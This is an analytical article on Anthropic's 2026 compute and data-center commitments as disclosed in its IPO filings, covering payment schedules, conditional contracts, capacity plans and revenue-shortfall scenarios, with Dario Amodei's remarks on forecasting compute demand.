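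Some of these commitments will last many years longer than the chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom for five years at a time, but that some of its power and data center agreements run for twenty, with payments that rise every year. Some of them require Anthropic to pay for compute it doesn't use and to cover fuel costs without a cap. Committing to buy power until the 2040s requires a much longer forecast than the one or two years Amodei described to Patel.

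Suppliers are lending to Anthropic as well. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom can finance $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9% a year. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash, so the debt grows. If it borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose this money in a bad year, when it would need it most.

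### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October but left the total of its commitments blank. Readers tried to work out the total from the parts and got very different answers.

| Date in 2026 | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | Forlini, from the prospectus |
| 26 October | up to $750 billion | Kahn, from the prospectus |
| 28 October | roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz, from the prospectus |
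| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's first amendment |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's second amendment |

Forlini added $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and then the chip leases. The prospectus gave several measures that overlap, so nobody could get a reliable total by adding them. (Forlini also dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, when Anthropic's own figure for purchase commitments was only $54.6 billion.)

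Anthropic's own totals are the best ones to use. The jump from $567 billion to $895.4 billion within a week came mostly from better counting, but some of the spending was new. For example, Rijo found that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

The $900.9 billion doesn't include all the compute payments Anthropic expected to make. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected another $150–175 billion of these payments, which it left out of its total. This is probably an update of the $125–150 billion estimate in the October prospectus. Including it brings Anthropic's planned spending to more than $1 trillion.

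### When the money is due

The 10 November amendment gives the payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 and those due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes reports both figures, and the others in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
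| 2031 – 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

About half of the total is therefore due by the end of 2030. The yearly amount drops after that because many of the contracts will have ended. Anthropic will presumably sign new ones if it is still growing.

Of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment, about $213.8 billion was conditional or cancellable, meaning that either someone had a right to end the contract or the supplier still had to find financing, a site or a permit. Cape Fear Advisors points out that almost none of this would reduce Anthropic's payments in the near future. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay in the first twelve months, only $4.3 billion was conditional or cancellable.

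A right to cancel protects Anthropic, but not all of the conditions do. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to lease a building, and Anthropic might then lose capacity it badly wants. Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers couldn't borrow, capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers. Musk competes with those companies for tenants, so he may have exaggerated.

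In an industry-wide slump, though, these conditions could help Anthropic. Lenders would probably lend less just as demand fell, some suppliers would fail to build, and Anthropic would owe them nothing. A contract that lapses when the supplier can't borrow would then protect Anthropic better than reselling compute, but only until the supplier has built the data center.

### What the commitments buy

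Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's expected capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. By these figures, Patel's guess of 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028 was about right for 2027 but too low for 2028.

Capacity would grow about 3.6-fold in 2026, 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, so growth in the last two years would fall short of the tripling Amodei expected from the industry. Anthropic still had time to order more for 2028. It may also have to commit more money to pay for the capacity it has planned. At Amodei's price, 15 gigawatts would cost $150–225 billion a year, well above the average of $117 billion a year it had committed for the period. The $150–175 billion not counted in the total would fill much of the gap if Anthropic spent it over about four years.

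### February's example with November's figures

The next table compares Amodei's trillion-dollar example with the commitments Anthropic had signed, using their total of $895.4 billion and annualized third-quarter revenue.

| | Amodei's example | Anthropic in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total commitment | $5 trillion | $895.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue when ordering | $10 billion | $68 billion |
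| Commitment as a multiple of revenue | 500 | 13 |
| Period | five years from the end of 2027 | up to 2045 |
| Highest average yearly bill | $1 trillion | $117 billion |
| That bill as a multiple of revenue | 100 | 1.7 |

The $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months was about equal to a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. That is a large expense for a company that also has to pay its staff. But to cover its compute, Anthropic has to grow less than twofold by about 2029, while Amodei's hypothetical company had to grow a hundredfold in two years.

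Anthropic's commitments grew roughly in line with its sales between the end of 2025 and November 2026, which is how Amodei told Patel he decided what to buy. The increase therefore does not show that Anthropic became less cautious after February. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun at the end of 2025. Together these came to at most $105 billion, or up to twelve times its revenue run rate of $9 billion. The $900.9 billion it disclosed in November was eleven times October's run rate of $81 billion.

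Anthropic could also afford compute more easily, as its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. The company said in its prospectus that it had underestimated its need for compute before, which was a reason to order more that it hadn't fully felt in February.

Commitments that stay at the same multiple of revenue can still become riskier if growth slows, as Anthropic expects. A company growing ninefold in a year can quickly outgrow a commitment of eleven times its revenue, but a company growing 50% a year can't.

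### What would happen if growth stopped

Amodei's test in February was whether a company could survive a forecast that was wrong by a year. Anthropic could easily survive such an error on its November figures. In the third quarter, its costs other than compute ran at about $23 billion a year, excluding the donation charge. If revenue stayed at $81 billion for a year, Anthropic would pay $70.7 billion for compute and $23 billion for everything else, leaving it about $13 billion short.

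It had far more than that available. In September it had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit. Its share listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), its last filing before the sale, lists the company as the seller of 97% of the shares on offer, so nearly all of the money went to Anthropic. The September funds and Anthropic's part of the proceeds come to about $225 billion.

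A longer period of disappointing revenue would be harder for Anthropic to withstand. The table covers October 2026 to the end of 2030, during which $451.6 billion of the commitments fall due. It assumes that other costs stay at $23 billion a year and that Anthropic meets all its signed commitments and buys nothing more.

| Revenue after October 2026 | Total revenue by the end of 2030 | Shortfall |
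|---|---|---|
| Grows 20% a year from $81 billion | $520 billion | $29 billion |
| Stays at $81 billion a year | $344 billion | $205 billion |
| Falls by a quarter and stays there | $258 billion | $291 billion |
| Falls by half and stays there | $172 billion | $377 billion |

Anthropic could just about survive more than four years without growth, but by then it would have spent nearly all its money and borrowed as much as it could. If revenue fell by half, it would run out of money in about 2029 unless it got out of about $150 billion of payments. The conditional and cancellable contracts total more than that, but outsiders can't tell how much of that total is due before 2031.

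These figures are rough and make Anthropic's position look slightly better than it is. If its sales stopped growing, Anthropic would probably have to cut its prices, and its lenders might withdraw credit. However, it could cut staff and other costs, and investors valued it at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, so it could sell more shares at the first sign of trouble. On balance, Anthropic looks able to survive slow growth but not a large, lasting fall in revenue.

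### Customers can leave at any time

Such a fall could happen quickly, because many of Anthropic's customers can leave or cut back with little or no notice. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. As of June, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic $10.8 billion, about 1.2% of what it has promised its suppliers. That amount would cover less than two months of the payments due by September 2027.

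So far customers have used this freedom to buy more. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention in September at about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. They would not have increased their spending that much under long fixed contracts, so Anthropic has gained a great deal from the same terms that now put it at risk.

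But companies that increase their spending this fast are still finding out how much AI they need, and some will decide they spent too much. They could also switch to a rival with a better model.

Revenue could fall even if Anthropic kept all its customers. Anthropic charges by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and it warned investors that competition might force it to cut its prices. If it charged a quarter less and customers used no more, revenue would fall by a quarter while the compute bill stayed the same. Over four years, that would produce the $291 billion shortfall in the table. People usually use more AI when it gets cheaper, so the actual loss would be smaller, but serving the extra use would also take compute.

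Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Going by the table, growth of a little over 20% a year would cover the contracts signed so far, so "rapidly" overstates what they require. Anthropic would need rapid growth if it kept signing contracts at the pace of 2026.

### Amodei on the day the shares began trading

Amodei gave an interview to the business channel CNBC on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). The site treated this as a surprising admission from one of the industry's largest buyers. He had made the same point at DealBook and to Patel, when Anthropic's commitments were about an eighth as large. Other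 people's investments, including those of chip companies, developers and their banks, now depend much more on his forecast.

In September, Amodei described AI's exponential growth as a warning sign and called for a slowdown, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Huamani (2026) lists Anthropic's rapid growth and its warnings of catastrophe among the company's contradictions, and adds that shareholders will now press it for profits. Amodei told CNBC that this was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now reach 200, and said Anthropic was choosing to drive at 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build its models the right way.

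Buying compute doesn't in itself contradict this. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, and a company that trained new models more slowly would have more chips left for both. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will do most of its "pacing" only if the whole industry does, and the contracts give Anthropic a reason to hope that the industry doesn't slow down much. In November, about $680 billion of its commitments were unconditional and couldn't be cancelled. If a slowdown held its revenue at October's level, Anthropic would still have to find roughly $205 billion by the end of 2030.
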